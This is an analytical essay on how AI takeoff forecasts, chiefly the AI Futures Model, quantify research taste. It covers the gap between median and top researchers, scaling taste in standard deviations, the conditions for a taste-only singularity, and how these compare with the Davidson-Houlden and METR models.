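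Programming experiments avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. The idea of the "10x programmer" goes back to *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), in which Sackman, Erikson and Grant tested whether direct access to a computer helps programmers. They found much larger differences between people than between working methods. Among 12 experienced programmers, the slowest spent 170 hours debugging one program and the fastest spent six, a ratio of 28 to 1. Lutz Prechelt objected in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading* (1999) that this ratio compares people who worked under different conditions. It also compares the fastest with the slowest, so one person who gets badly stuck can make it huge.

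Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister had a much larger sample. In the contests they describe in *Peopleware* (1987), more than 600 developers from 92 companies wrote and tested the same program at their usual desks. The best did about ten times as well as the worst, but only about 2.5 times as well as the median. The better-performing half earned less than 10% more than the other half. Developers from the same company tended to perform alike, either because companies hire similar people or because some workplaces are quieter than others. Some of the gap between the best and the median may therefore be due to the workplace.

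Giving everyone the same task rules out most differences in credit and in luck with projects, but it also leaves hardly any room for research taste. The 2.5 is therefore best compared with the factor of 1.9 that remains for skills other than taste in the survey of eight. The two figures are fairly close, given how crude both are.

### What star scientists add

A top researcher may also make other people more productive. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. These deaths work a little like an experiment because they were unrelated to how well the collaborators' research was going. After a star died, collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

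Each collaborator loses little, but a star has many collaborators. If fifty people each lose 6%, the total loss equals the output of three of them. This fits the idea behind the 2.5, that a company's best researchers already raise the output of everyone around them. A survey answer about "the best" may include this help, which an AI that only matches the researcher's own choice of experiments wouldn't provide.

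Stars can also hold others back. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a star died, scientists who had never worked with them published about 8% more in the star's field, and these papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Some of a star's prominence may therefore come from influence over a field, which discourages newcomers with different ideas. At an AI company, a famous researcher could get chips for a mediocre project while a better project waits.

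Early luck can give a researcher a lasting advantage in resources. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding*, compared young Dutch scientists whose grant applications scored just above or just below the funding cut-off. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding as the losers, even though their scores had been nearly identical. An AI researcher whose first big experiment happens to succeed may likewise get more compute for the next one and so build a better record, which colleagues will then attribute to taste.

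Forecasters need to know the gap that would remain if the best and median researchers had the same chips, colleagues and reputation. The studies of scientists don't isolate this gap. They make a gap of several times plausible, but they also give reasons to expect that people who judge by results, as the eight friends presumably did, will overestimate how much of it is due to skill.

### Best of how many?

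Even a perfect survey would need to specify the group from which "the best" researcher is drawn. A respondent asked about the best researcher at a company might consider all 1,000 researchers there or only the 100 working on similar problems. The table shows how much the choice of group matters if the spread is lognormal. Like the December model, it treats the best of 1,000 as the researcher at the 99.9th percentile, and it applies the same rule to the other groups.

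| Best of | Standard deviations above the median | Multiple of the median, if 3.7 describes the best of 1,000 | Multiple of the median, if 3.7 describes the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 |

If a respondent thinking of 100 colleagues says the best is 3.7 times as good as the median, that answer implies that the best of 1,000 would be 5.7 times as good. A modeller who enters 3.7 as the value for the best of 1,000 will understate the gap by more than the whole difference between the forecasters' August 2026 estimates.

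The choice of median matters even more. AI companies hire selectively, and Kokotajlo and Lifland think that the median researcher at a leading company probably has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. They put the best researcher at such a company at 3.25 times the company's median, which would make that person about 10 to 33 times as good as the median of the field. These are guesses, but anyone who compares AI with "a median AI researcher" and then applies a multiplier from inside a company will be wrong by a large factor.

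An example shows that the guesses are consistent with each other. Suppose that taste across the whole field is lognormal, and a company of 1,000 hires only from the top 1%. Its median researcher is then 2.6 standard deviations above the field's median, and its best is 4.3 above. If the best is 3.7 times as good as the company's median, each standard deviation in the field multiplies taste by about 2.2. The company's median researcher is then about seven times as good as the field's, within the range of three to ten. No company selects people this accurately, so the true difference between the two medians may be smaller.

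Selection also changes the spread within the company, because many staff are only just good enough to be hired and a few are far better. In the example, the researcher at the 90th percentile is 1.5 times as good as the company's median, and the best is 2.5 times as good as that researcher. If each standard deviation within the company multiplied quality by the same factor, these ratios would be 1.7 and 2.2. The check used in the survey of 12 would give a ratio of about 1.2 for this company. The survey's ratio was 1.01, which is weak evidence against this pattern.

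Lifland and colleagues now compare a SAR with the world's best researchers, who are better still than the best at a typical company. Suppose the top 1% of researchers in a larger field were split evenly among ten companies like the one in the example. The best of these 10,000 researchers would be about 1.5 times as good as the best researcher at a typical company, and about 5.4 times as good as the median researcher at any of the ten.

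## Standard deviations as a scale for research taste

The median-to-top multiplier compares only two researchers. A forecaster also needs to place everyone between them, as well as AI systems that are better than both. The AI Futures Model does this by counting standard deviations from the company's median researcher, whose taste it sets at 1. The top researcher is 3.09 standard deviations above the median and has a taste of 3.7. Because the model treats taste as lognormal, one formula then covers everybody else, with s as the number of standard deviations above the median:

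taste = 3.7^(s / 3.09)

Each standard deviation multiplies taste by 1.53, and it takes 1.64 of them to double it.

The formula converts a percentile rank in research taste into the value gained from each experiment, and vice versa. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the first superhuman coder would have the taste of a researcher at the company's 25th percentile. That is 0.67 standard deviations below the median, so such an AI would get about 0.75 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. An AI that gets twice as much as the median researcher is 1.64 standard deviations above the median, so its taste is better than that of about 95% of the staff.

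### Placing AI on the scale

The model assumes that each doubling of effective compute improves AI taste by the same number of standard deviations, whether the AI is still a poor researcher or already better than any human. The modeller has to supply the AI's level of taste when it becomes an automated coder and the taste slope, which is the number of standard deviations it gains from a given amount of progress. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who went through the model with its makers, noted that the time from automated coder to artificial superintelligence is very sensitive to the taste slope.

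Until August 2026, Lifland's median for the slope was 2.1 standard deviations. The increase in effective compute that this slope covers can be inferred from other numbers. With the AI Futures Project's median parameters of December 2025, each doubling of effective compute brings 0.248 doublings of taste. One standard deviation is 0.61 doublings of taste, so doubling effective compute adds 0.41 standard deviations. If the slope was already 2.1 in December, it must cover about 5.2 doublings of effective compute, a 36-fold increase. This is probably meant to be a year of progress, since a tenfold improvement in software, Epoch AI's best guess for one year, and 3.6-fold growth in training compute would together produce the same increase.

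On these numbers, an AI with the median researcher's taste needs another 7.6 doublings of effective compute, or nearly 200 times as much, to match the top researcher.

The AI Futures Project estimated the slope from historical data on how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various metrics. For example, if programs took three years to get from the median player to the 99.9th percentile in a game, they gained about one standard deviation a year. This is a reasonable place to start, since nobody had a long record of AI research taste itself. But a metric with a long history usually has a clear score, and AI tends to improve fastest where it can practise against one. Research also keeps changing, unlike the rules of a game, and one reader of the model argued that taste comes from experience with experiments and becomes outdated as the field enters new areas. Both points suggest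 that the historical slope could be too steep for research taste.

The starting point is even more of a guess. In the AI Futures Project's December post, Kokotajlo explained that the model pairs a chosen coding time horizon (the length of coding task an AI can handle) with a guessed level of skill at selecting experiments. He would have preferred to link taste to how much AI speeds up coding. As a check, he looked at May 2030, when AI multiplies coding labour about tenfold under his own settings. AI would then have the taste of a median AI company researcher, which he thought sounded about right.

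Less than a year later, the date had moved by more than three and a half years. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate of the current speedup, the median date for AI to reach a median researcher's taste was September 2026, and the median date for SAR was February 2027. These dates imply that AI climbs about three standard deviations in five months, doubling its taste roughly every two and a half months. This inference is rough because the two medians need not come from the same simulated future. A simpler extrapolation in the same update, which assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further, puts SAR in July or September 2027.

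### Nine standard deviations above the median

SIAR is the first level on the scale beyond the human range. Its lead over the top researcher is twice the top researcher's lead over the median, which puts it about 9.3 standard deviations above the median. Its taste is then 3.7 cubed, or about 51 times the median researcher's.

No company employs anyone like this, so the AI Futures Project defines such positions with a thought experiment. It imagines drawing any number of researchers from the process that produced the company's staff, for example by sampling parallel Earths. The AI's percentile among them is then converted to standard deviations. At 9.3 standard deviations, only about one researcher in 10^20 would be as good as the AI. If each parallel Earth had one such company with a thousand researchers, finding one would require searching about 10^17 Earths.

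Because the calculation cubes the median-to-top multiplier, small disagreements about human researchers become large disagreements about SIAR:

| Median-to-top multiplier | Factor per standard deviation | SIAR's taste, median researcher = 1 | SIAR's taste, top researcher = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 1.46 | 34 | 11 |
| 3.7 | 1.53 | 51 | 14 |
| 4 | 1.57 | 64 | 16 |
| 4.35 | 1.61 | 82 | 19 |
| 6.25 | 1.81 | 244 | 39 |

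Going from 3.7 to Halstead's 4.35 raises SIAR's taste by 62%. If a modeller mistakenly uses the survey answer for all research skills, SIAR comes out almost five times as good as in the December model (last row).

Kwa doubted that the extrapolation means anything. He had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the human median could find research ideas 50 times as good. One of the modellers replied that the model caps taste, so growth is slower than exponential in practice, and that an exponential is a good approximation around the human range. The modeller also pointed to the survey of 12 people, in which the gap per standard deviation looked about constant up to the top researcher.

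This answers only part of the doubt, because the survey stops at about three standard deviations and Kwa was asking about the other six. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the top humans at selecting experiments, because they saw no sharp diminishing returns near the top of the human range. With 3.7 as the multiplier, that limit on taste is more than 16 standard deviations above the top researcher. A SIAR is only about six above, so the limit would do little to slow an AI on its way to SIAR.

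Kwa's objection is weaker if one reads 9.3 standard deviations as "51 times the median", because the model doesn't depend on how rare such a person would be. It does depend on AI taste continuing to improve at the same rate per doubling of effective compute long after it surpasses that of every human. Whether AI research speeds up by itself also depends on this assumption.

### The taste-only singularity

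As AI software improves, researchers use up the easier ideas, and each further improvement takes more work. The model describes this with a parameter called beta. Each time software efficiency doubles, the research effort needed for the next doubling grows by a factor of 2^beta, which is a 24% increase at the median beta of 0.315.

AI's research taste improves at the same time, which makes each experiment more productive. In the model, m is the number of taste doublings per doubling of effective compute, and its median is the 0.248 used above. The AI Futures Project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where, once AI does all the research, gains in taste alone make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. This definition excludes any help from more compute or better coding, and it ignores the limits of intelligence, which slow progress somewhat in the full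 model.

A taste-only singularity requires m to be greater than beta. With the median values, software efficiency has to double about four times (1/0.248), a 16-fold improvement, before taste doubles once. The next improvement of the same size then takes 2.4 times as much effort. Twice the taste offsets only part of this, so the next doubling of taste takes 2.4/2, or about 1.2, times as long. In general, each doubling of taste takes 2^(beta/m − 1) times as long as the one before, so with these medians the doublings keep getting slower and there is no taste-only singularity.

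The ratio can never fall below 0.5, because even if ideas didn't get harder to find, taste would only double from one step to the next, which would at most halve the time. The AI Futures Project calls this a limitation of the model, but a ratio of 0.5 is still explosive. The steps would take 1, 1/2, 1/4 of the original time and so on, so infinitely many would fit into twice the time of the first if nothing else slowed progress.

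The April 2025 forecast was much more aggressive. It used r, the number of doublings in the value of AI labour per doubling of cumulative research effort. The equivalent in the December model is m divided by beta. The earlier forecast used 2.77 for r in one place and 1.56 in another, so each doubling took 0.64 to 0.78 times as long as the last. The December medians give an r of 0.79. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to its new estimate of how quickly AI taste improves.

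There is a lot of uncertainty around those medians. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% the ratio was below 0.7, which is about what the April forecast assumed. Among simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% were at least as aggressive as the April forecast, about twice the share in all simulations. This is partly because the modellers assumed that fast gains in coding and in taste tend to go together.

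Crossing the threshold makes less difference at first than the word "singularity" suggests. If the multiplier is 3.7, taste has to double 3.8 times between SAR and SIAR. At the median ratio of 1.2, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so all 3.8 doublings take about 5.0 times as long as the first. At the threshold, where every doubling takes the same time, they take 3.8 times as long as the first, and at a ratio of 0.7 they take 2.5 times as long. The gap widens as the number of doublings grows. After ten doublings at the median ratio, the next takes more than six times as long as the first.

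The full model also includes growing compute and better coding, so AI can improve quickly even without a taste-only singularity. But a better training method helps only once a company has trained a model with it. Lifland and colleagues added this delay to the model in August 2026, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### How close the threshold is

Starting from the December medians, m has to rise by only 27% to reach the threshold. The table below shows how much some plausible changes would move m. The figures are simple calculations from the published medians with beta held at 0.315, not results of the full model.

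| Assumption | m | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 medians (slope 2.1, multiplier 3.7) | 0.248 | 21% longer |
| Multiplier 3.25 | 0.223 | 33% longer |
| Multiplier 5.3 | 0.315 | About equal |
| Multiplier 6.25 | 0.347 | 6% shorter |
| 3.7 describes the best of 100, not of 1,000 | 0.329 | 3% shorter |
| Lifland, August 2026 (slope 2.3, multiplier 4) | 0.288 | 7% longer |
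| Halstead, August 2026 (slope 2.69, multiplier 4.35) | 0.357 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 (slope 3, multiplier 4) | 0.375 | 11% shorter |

The multiplier alone can move the model across the threshold, but only by rising to about 5.3, well above all three forecasters' medians. The slope only has to rise from 2.1 to 2.7. In August 2026, Halstead's and Kokotajlo's medians were therefore on one side of the threshold and Lifland's on the other, if all three use roughly the same beta. Disagreement about the slope accounts for most of the difference between them.

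The row for the best of 100 depends on how the slope was estimated. If 3.7 describes the best of 100, who is only 2.33 standard deviations above the median, each standard deviation represents a larger improvement, so an AI that gains a fixed number of them improves faster. If the historical data instead measure how long AI takes to get from the median human to the best one, the number of standard deviations between them cancels out, and m stays at 0.248 whether the group has 100 members or 1,000.

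A mismatch between populations could have a larger effect. The taste scale uses the spread among researchers at one company, whereas a historical metric may compare AI with a much broader group, such as everyone who plays a game. One standard deviation among all researchers is a larger difference in ability than one among researchers who have already been highly selected. The invented company, for example, hires only the top 1% of its field. One standard deviation in the whole field multiplies taste by about 2.2, compared with 1.53 on the company scale. If AI gains 2.1 of the field's standard deviations, rather than the 2.1 company standard deviations assumed in the model, m rises to about 0.45, far above the threshold. The slope and the multiplier therefore have to refer to the same population.

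TasteVal provides more direct evidence on the slope. Jaffe and Sherburn compared AI systems' experimental taste with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Taste doubled every 15.7 ECI points until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and has doubled every 4.6 points since then (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8). The AI Futures Model treats ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so if the slope were constant, taste would have doubled after the same number of ECI points throughout.

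The rate more than tripled, far more than the 27% increase needed to reach the threshold. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent trend into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste grows as fast per ECI point in frontier research as it does on eight tasks that each use a single chip and have quick, reliable scoring.

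Even if easy scoring inflates AI's measured taste, it may not distort the slope. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four of the tasks, the measured taste of an older and a newer model fell by similar proportions. The gap between the two models, which is what matters for a slope, stayed about the same. Two models and four tasks are too few to settle this, though. TasteVal also omits problem choice, which is a more serious concern. If AI is getting better at designing experiments much faster than at picking problems worth solving, its overall taste will improve more slowly than its TasteVal score.

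The recent acceleration also appears only when TasteVal measures taste by the compute needed to reach a given score. The quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear break. Both trends can be real because an expert may spend many hours on a tiny improvement late in a project, so an AI that is only slightly better can reach the expert's final score in half the time. The compute measure is closer to what the AI Futures Model needs, but it can make a small lead in results look like a large lead in taste.

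TasteVal is therefore good evidence that the slope has recently been steeper than the December model assumed, but weaker evidence that it will stay that steep over the nine standard deviations from the median researcher to SIAR. The slope has already changed once within three years, and the model cannot represent such a change.

### Distance in years of human research

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland expressed the same distances in years of work by human researchers without AI help or additional compute. They estimated that getting from an AI equal to the company's median researcher to a SAR would take five years of this work, with an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years.

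Most of those five years come from their four-year estimate of the time from SC to SAR, which applies if the first SC isn't already a SAR. They added up to three years for the time from the automated median researcher to SC. They got this figure by converting up to three calendar months at five times the normal speed of progress, but that equals at most 15 months of human research. This error hardly affects the median, since four years plus up to 15 months still includes five years.

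The estimate for the step from SAR to SIAR assumes that each doubling of all research done so far multiplies the value of AI labour by a fixed factor. The total is put at about ten years of research, at the 2025 pace, when the automated median researcher arrives. Reaching SAR takes another five years of research, which multiplies the total by 1.5, or about 0.6 doublings. The step from SAR to SIAR is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5 squared, from 15 to about 34 years. The median estimate for this step is therefore 19 years. If the first step takes ten years instead of five, the total doubles to 20 and must then quadruple to 80, so the second step takes 60 years.

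Doubling the first estimate therefore more than triples the second. If the first step takes one year, the formula gives 2.3 years for the second, and if it takes 25 years, the formula gives nearly 400. So Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation produced an 80% interval from 2.3 to 380 years for the second step. Three forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a combined estimate of 11.5 years for the same step, with a range from 1.75 to 27, assuming that SAR arrives in 2027.

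Years of human research are easier to picture than standard deviations, and people can compare them with the history of the field. Kokotajlo and Lifland did this with game-playing AI, counting about a decade from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a system that learns from far less data, although the actual gap was about six years. But measuring in years combines how much better AI has to become with how hard it is to make AI better, whereas the December model separates them.

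The December medians can also be converted into years. Suppose a human staff can at first improve software tenfold a year, and each further doubling gets harder at the rate given by beta. The staff would then take about six years to raise AI taste from the median researcher's level to the top researcher's, close to the April estimate of five. Reaching SIAR from there would take about 190 years, ten times the April estimate. Starting at threefold a year instead would roughly double both figures. The gap between the median and the best researcher is therefore fairly similar in the two forecasts, and the large difference between them comes from how quickly further improvements are assumed to become harder.

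## How many median researchers a top researcher is worth

In the AI Futures Model, one top researcher is worth far more than 3.7 median researchers, even though the model gives the top researcher a research taste of 3.7 and the median researcher a taste of 1. This is because taste and staff numbers enter the model in different places, and only better taste increases the speed of research proportionally. With some settings, no number of median researchers can match one top researcher.

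The exchange rate is easiest to define for a whole staff. Suppose everyone at a company has median taste. The exchange rate is how many times larger the staff would have to be, with the same median taste, for research to go as fast as it would if the original staff all had a top researcher's taste.

### Why taste beats headcount

The AI Futures Project multiplies two quantities to get the research effort that drives software progress:

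research effort = T × X

T is the average research taste of whoever chooses the experiments. X is experiment throughput, the rate at which the company gets experiments done, and it depends on coding labour and compute:

N = L^0.5

K = C^0.65

X = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is the amount of coding labour and C is the compute available for experiments. Both are simplest to measure relative to today, so that each starts at 1. The exponent of 0.5 is the parallelisation penalty. Four times as many coders get only twice as much done, because they duplicate work and wait for each other. N is the coding labour that remains after this penalty. In the model, it is called serial coding labour because doubling it is like having the same coders work twice as fast. K is compute after a similar but milder penalty.

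The weight a sets how much compute matters compared with coding, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is zero, enough of either input can make up for any shortage of the other. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcer input limits research. The model's median value for ρ is −0.155.

Raising serial coding labour 3.7-fold takes 3.7², or about 14, times as many coders. But this speeds up only the coding, and experiments still need chips. The effect on research as a whole depends on a. Lifland's recollection that unlimited coding labour would speed up research about 15-fold implies that a is 0.66. At that value, doubling the number of coders speeds up research by 12%, doubling experiment compute speeds it up by 34%, and doubling taste doubles its speed. Having a hundred times as many coders would also double the speed of research, as would giving everyone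 the taste of a researcher at the company's 95th percentile.

Matching a 3.7-fold gain in taste would take about 20,000 times as many coders, so a company with 200 coders would need four million. The table shows how the number of coders needed changes with the median-to-top multiplier and with the limit on what coding labour can achieve. The forecasters' 90% interval for that limit runs from 2 to 201.

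| Speedup from unlimited coders | Multiplier 3.25 | Multiplier 3.7 | Multiplier 4.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No number is enough | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 15 | 5,500 times the coders | 20,000 | 110,000 |
| 201 | 100 times the coders | 170 | 340 |

These are simple calculations from the December 2025 medians, and Lifland and colleagues have since changed parts of the model. The larger figures should not be read literally, because no one has seen a company multiply its number of coders by 20,000. But they show that the median researcher is a poor unit for measuring quality. In the middle row, raising the multiplier by 18%, from 3.7 to 4.35, makes the top researcher worth nearly six times as many coders.

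The calculation also assumes that extra staff only write code, but they could spend weeks checking the design of each experiment before it runs. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers, lists several ways abundant AI labour could get more out of limited compute, such as removing subtle bugs, running experiments at a smaller scale and stopping bad ones early. Some of this takes diligence more than brilliance, so a large staff of median researchers could raise the value of each experiment. In the AI Futures Model, only better taste can do that. To the extent that extra staff can do it too, the figures in the table are too high and "no number is enough" is too strong.

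### Averaging the taste of humans and AI

A real company employs researchers of varying ability, so the model needs a rule for combining them. It assumes that AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than the AI's, then takes the plain average of taste over the whole team, human and AI.

The figures below illustrate the effect for a large company whose researchers' taste is lognormally distributed, with the top researcher at 3.7. They are not output from the full model, and they assume that one AI takes over the work of each researcher it replaces.

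| AI's level | AI's taste | Average taste of the team | Gain over humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.09 | – |
| 25th percentile | 0.75 | 1.13 | 4% |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.23 | 12% |
| One standard deviation above the median | 1.53 | 1.59 | 46% |
| Top researcher | 3.70 | 3.70 | 238% |

The average taste of human researchers is above the median of 1 because a few excellent researchers raise it. When AI reaches the median, it replaces the lower half of the staff, whose average taste is 0.74. The upper half stays, with an average of 1.45, so the team's average becomes (1 + 1.45) / 2, or 1.23. AI as good as the median researcher therefore makes the company's choice of experiments only 12% better. Most of the gain comes later, when AI surpasses the researchers in the upper half.

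Kwa doubted that a plain average is right. A few leaders set the direction for everyone else, so they probably add more to a company's taste than their share of the headcount suggests. In the model, replacing the best of 1,000 researchers with a median one lowers average taste by only about 0.25%.

Even a loss this small can be expensive, because taste multiplies the value of the whole research budget. If a company spends $10 billion a year on research, a 0.25% loss costs it at least $25 million. The very high pay of star researchers is therefore consistent with the plain average, though not evidence for it.

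One of the modellers replied that they had intended to replace the average with something else but had run out of time. A more faithful version would need a separate compute budget for each human and each AI, which would make the model much more complicated. The modeller added that the model leaves out the possibility that human and AI taste complement each other. A human and an AI with equal taste might make different mistakes and so choose better together than either would alone.

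The April 2025 forecast suggests how much Kwa's objection could matter. In it, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a real staff is halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between a staff of median researchers and one where everyone matches the best. If this also holds for taste alone, the human staff has an effective taste of √3.7, or 1.92, instead of 1.09. An AI with median taste would then add little or nothing, because the company's leaders would be making better choices without it. The AI would have to reach about the 94th percentile to match the existing staff, and an AI as good as the top researcher would improve the company's choices 1.9-fold instead of 3.4-fold.

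If leaders matter more than the model assumes, the best human researchers are worth more, but AI has to be more capable before it helps, and replacing everyone with AI brings a smaller gain. A planner who uses the plain average could wrongly expect a modest benefit from median-level AI.

### Counting everything in parallel workers

Davidson and Houlden's model for Forethought treats an improvement in AI capability as extra workers, equal in number to the additional copies of the AI that would have been equally useful. Software "doubles" in the model when an improvement helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies in parallel would.

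With compute fixed, the speed of progress in their model grows in proportion to

(P^0.6)^0.5 = P^0.3

where P is the number of parallel workers. The 0.6 is their parallelisation penalty, slightly milder than the 0.5 in the AI Futures Model. The other exponent is the share of software progress that they attribute to labour, as opposed to compute for experiments. They know of no good evidence for the 0.6, and for the combined exponent of 0.3 they use a range from 0.15 to 0.6.

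A staff with 3.7 times the taste is then worth 78 times as many median researchers, since 78^0.3 is 3.7. At the ends of Davidson and Houlden's range for the exponent, the multiple is 9 or about 6,100. They don't make this calculation, but they expect the best human researcher to be worth "much more than 30 average human researchers". This fits their median exponent of 0.3, at which 30 times as many workers would speed up progress only 2.8-fold.

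The difficulty is converting capability gains into workers. Suppose a better training method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. A company can use the saving to train a more capable model, and Davidson and Houlden have to decide how many doublings of the workforce this is worth. They settle on 2, which is between the roughly 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the roughly 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity.

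This choice doubles their first estimate of r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, from 1.4 to 2.8. After several other adjustments, their median is 1.2. If they had counted one doubling of the workforce instead of two and kept the other adjustments, their median would have been about 0.6. Progress accelerates by itself only if r is above 1, so the conversion determines whether their median meets that condition.

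The AI Futures Project objects to parallel workers as a unit mainly because it expects better taste to drive any explosion in software progress. In principle the unit shouldn't matter, because a modeller who converts a 3.7-fold gain into 78 workers and converts them back into speed with the same exponent will recover the 3.7. But if the 78 comes from one source and the exponent from another, the errors don't cancel. With an exponent of 0.6, for example, those 78 workers would speed up progress almost 14-fold.

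The unit also doesn't distinguish between kinds of improvement. Davidson and Houlden quote Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold increase in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. If the whole increase came from better software, their factor of two would turn it into a trillion-fold increase in workers. On their assumptions, the extra copies and higher speed account for only about a ten-thousand-fold increase. The remaining factor of 100 million is a gain in quality counted as extra workers. A reader who imagines a trillion times as many ordinary researchers will have the wrong picture of the company, even if the projected speed is right.

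The AI Futures Project can tell these cases apart, but it had to guess how taste improves with effective compute. Davidson and Houlden have better data to start from, namely records of how efficiency has grown along with the number of researchers. But those records don't show how much research benefits from smarter models, so Davidson and Houlden have to guess that part too.

### A model with only one skill

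The February 2026 model from METR, which Kwa built, has no separate measure of taste. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Apart from the growing difficulty of finding improvements, the speed of software progress is proportional to

[H / (1 − f)]^x × C^y

H is the number of human researchers, f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, and C is compute. The exponents x and y set how much progress responds to labour and to compute, respectively. Humans work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does half of the tasks, the same staff can put twice as much effort into each of the others, which counts as twice the labour. METR assumes that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which would mean AI was already multiplying labour by 1.33 to 2.

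The AI Futures Model treats coding in a similar way but lets tasks replace each other a little. Its formula is

L = [average of G^(−2) over all coding tasks]^(−1/2)

where G is the human and AI labour applied to a task. If AI does half of the tasks at no real cost, L rises 2.8-fold, compared with twofold in METR's model. At 90% automation, the two figures are 32 and 10. METR made its assumption stricter on purpose, to get a conservative forecast.

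Neither formula includes the quality of the human researchers. In the AI Futures Model, their judgement appears in T. METR's model omits it entirely, so the only way to represent a top researcher is to count that person as several people. At the midpoints of METR's ranges, x is about 0.21, and matching a 3.7-fold gain would take about 490 times as many people. Over the full ranges, that multiple runs from about 40 to several hundred thousand.

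Kwa treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires, and leaves out the superhuman taste that might come later. The assumption of continuity is reasonable, because someone who codes an experiment makes dozens of small decisions about what to measure and what to skip, and it would be odd if AI became excellent at those but remained hopeless at slightly larger ones. With this approach, METR also doesn't have to estimate a taste slope, on which the AI Futures Model depends heavily.

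METR's model treats two AI systems as identical if they can do the same fraction of tasks, even if one chooses far better experiments. It therefore can't estimate how much a company would gain by replacing median-level AI with top-level AI. METR warns that superhuman research taste could make AI improve faster after automation than the model implies.

### Can enough labour make up for scarce compute?

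METR multiplies labour and compute together, which is the same as setting ρ to zero. Davidson and Houlden also use this form, called a Cobb-Douglas function. Under it, a large enough team can match any gain in research taste, however scarce compute is. In the AI Futures Model, ρ is slightly negative, so the gain from adding researchers has a limit.

According to METR, Lifland rejected Cobb-Douglas because it implies that a fixed staff with unlimited compute would make unlimited progress, which he found implausible. Kwa found this less implausible, because a company with infinite compute might reach superintelligence within weeks and then, within months, develop algorithms that would take humans billions of years with today's compute. He also pointed out that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period his model covers, so the choice of Cobb-Douglas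 hardly affects the dates he forecasts.

It strongly affects the exchange rate between quality and quantity, because matching a top-level staff by headcount takes a much larger change in that ratio. The figures below keep the weight on compute at 0.66 and the multiplier at 3.7.

| ρ | Speedup from unlimited coders | Coders needed to match top taste |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 2,000 times as many |
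| −0.155 | 15 | 20,000 times as many |
| −0.4 | 2.9 | No number is enough |

The next few hires would add almost the same amount in all three rows, so a company can't find out which row is right by hiring a few more people.

History seems to be evidence against strongly negative values. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown perhaps 100-million-fold, while the number of researchers has grown about 1,000-fold. If labour and compute were poor substitutes, the shortage of researchers should by now have made extra chips almost worthless, but companies still badly want more of both.

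The reply is that companies need experiments close in size to their largest models, not chips as such. Those models have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments a company can run has changed much less than the supply of chips has. Data on spending at four AI companies suggest that labour replaces compute easily if one counts computing power, but hardly at all if one counts near-frontier experiments. The second measure seems closer to what limits research, since a method that works in a tiny model often fails in a large one. But the data rely on a lot of guesswork.

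Better research taste is valuable whichever side is right, because it improves whatever experiments a company can run. The two sides disagree about how much a company can achieve without it. If experiments are the scarce input, a company with only median-level AI can't make up for the AI's weaker judgement by running more copies.

### Copies, speed and shared mistakes

A company can also use its chips to make each AI think faster instead of running more copies. In Davidson and Houlden's model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8-fold, while making the same researchers think 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold. Faster thinking avoids the parallelisation penalty because the work isn't split among more researchers. Matching one researcher who is 30 times as fast would take about 290 copies at normal speed, or 900 with the harsher penalty in the AI Futures Model.

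This comparison overstates the value of speed, because a fast thinker still has to wait for experiments to finish. Trammell points out that some of the computations in an experiment must happen one after another. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but each takes as long as before unless the chips get faster. In a footnote to the December 2025 model, Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to think more about such delays, since the model assumes that the bottleneck is the amount of compute.

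The penalty for copies might also differ between AI and humans. The AI Futures Model uses the same penalty for both, and one of the modellers agreed that this isn't ideal. New copies of an AI can start with everything the others know and can read each other's logs immediately, whereas a new employee needs months of training. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together.

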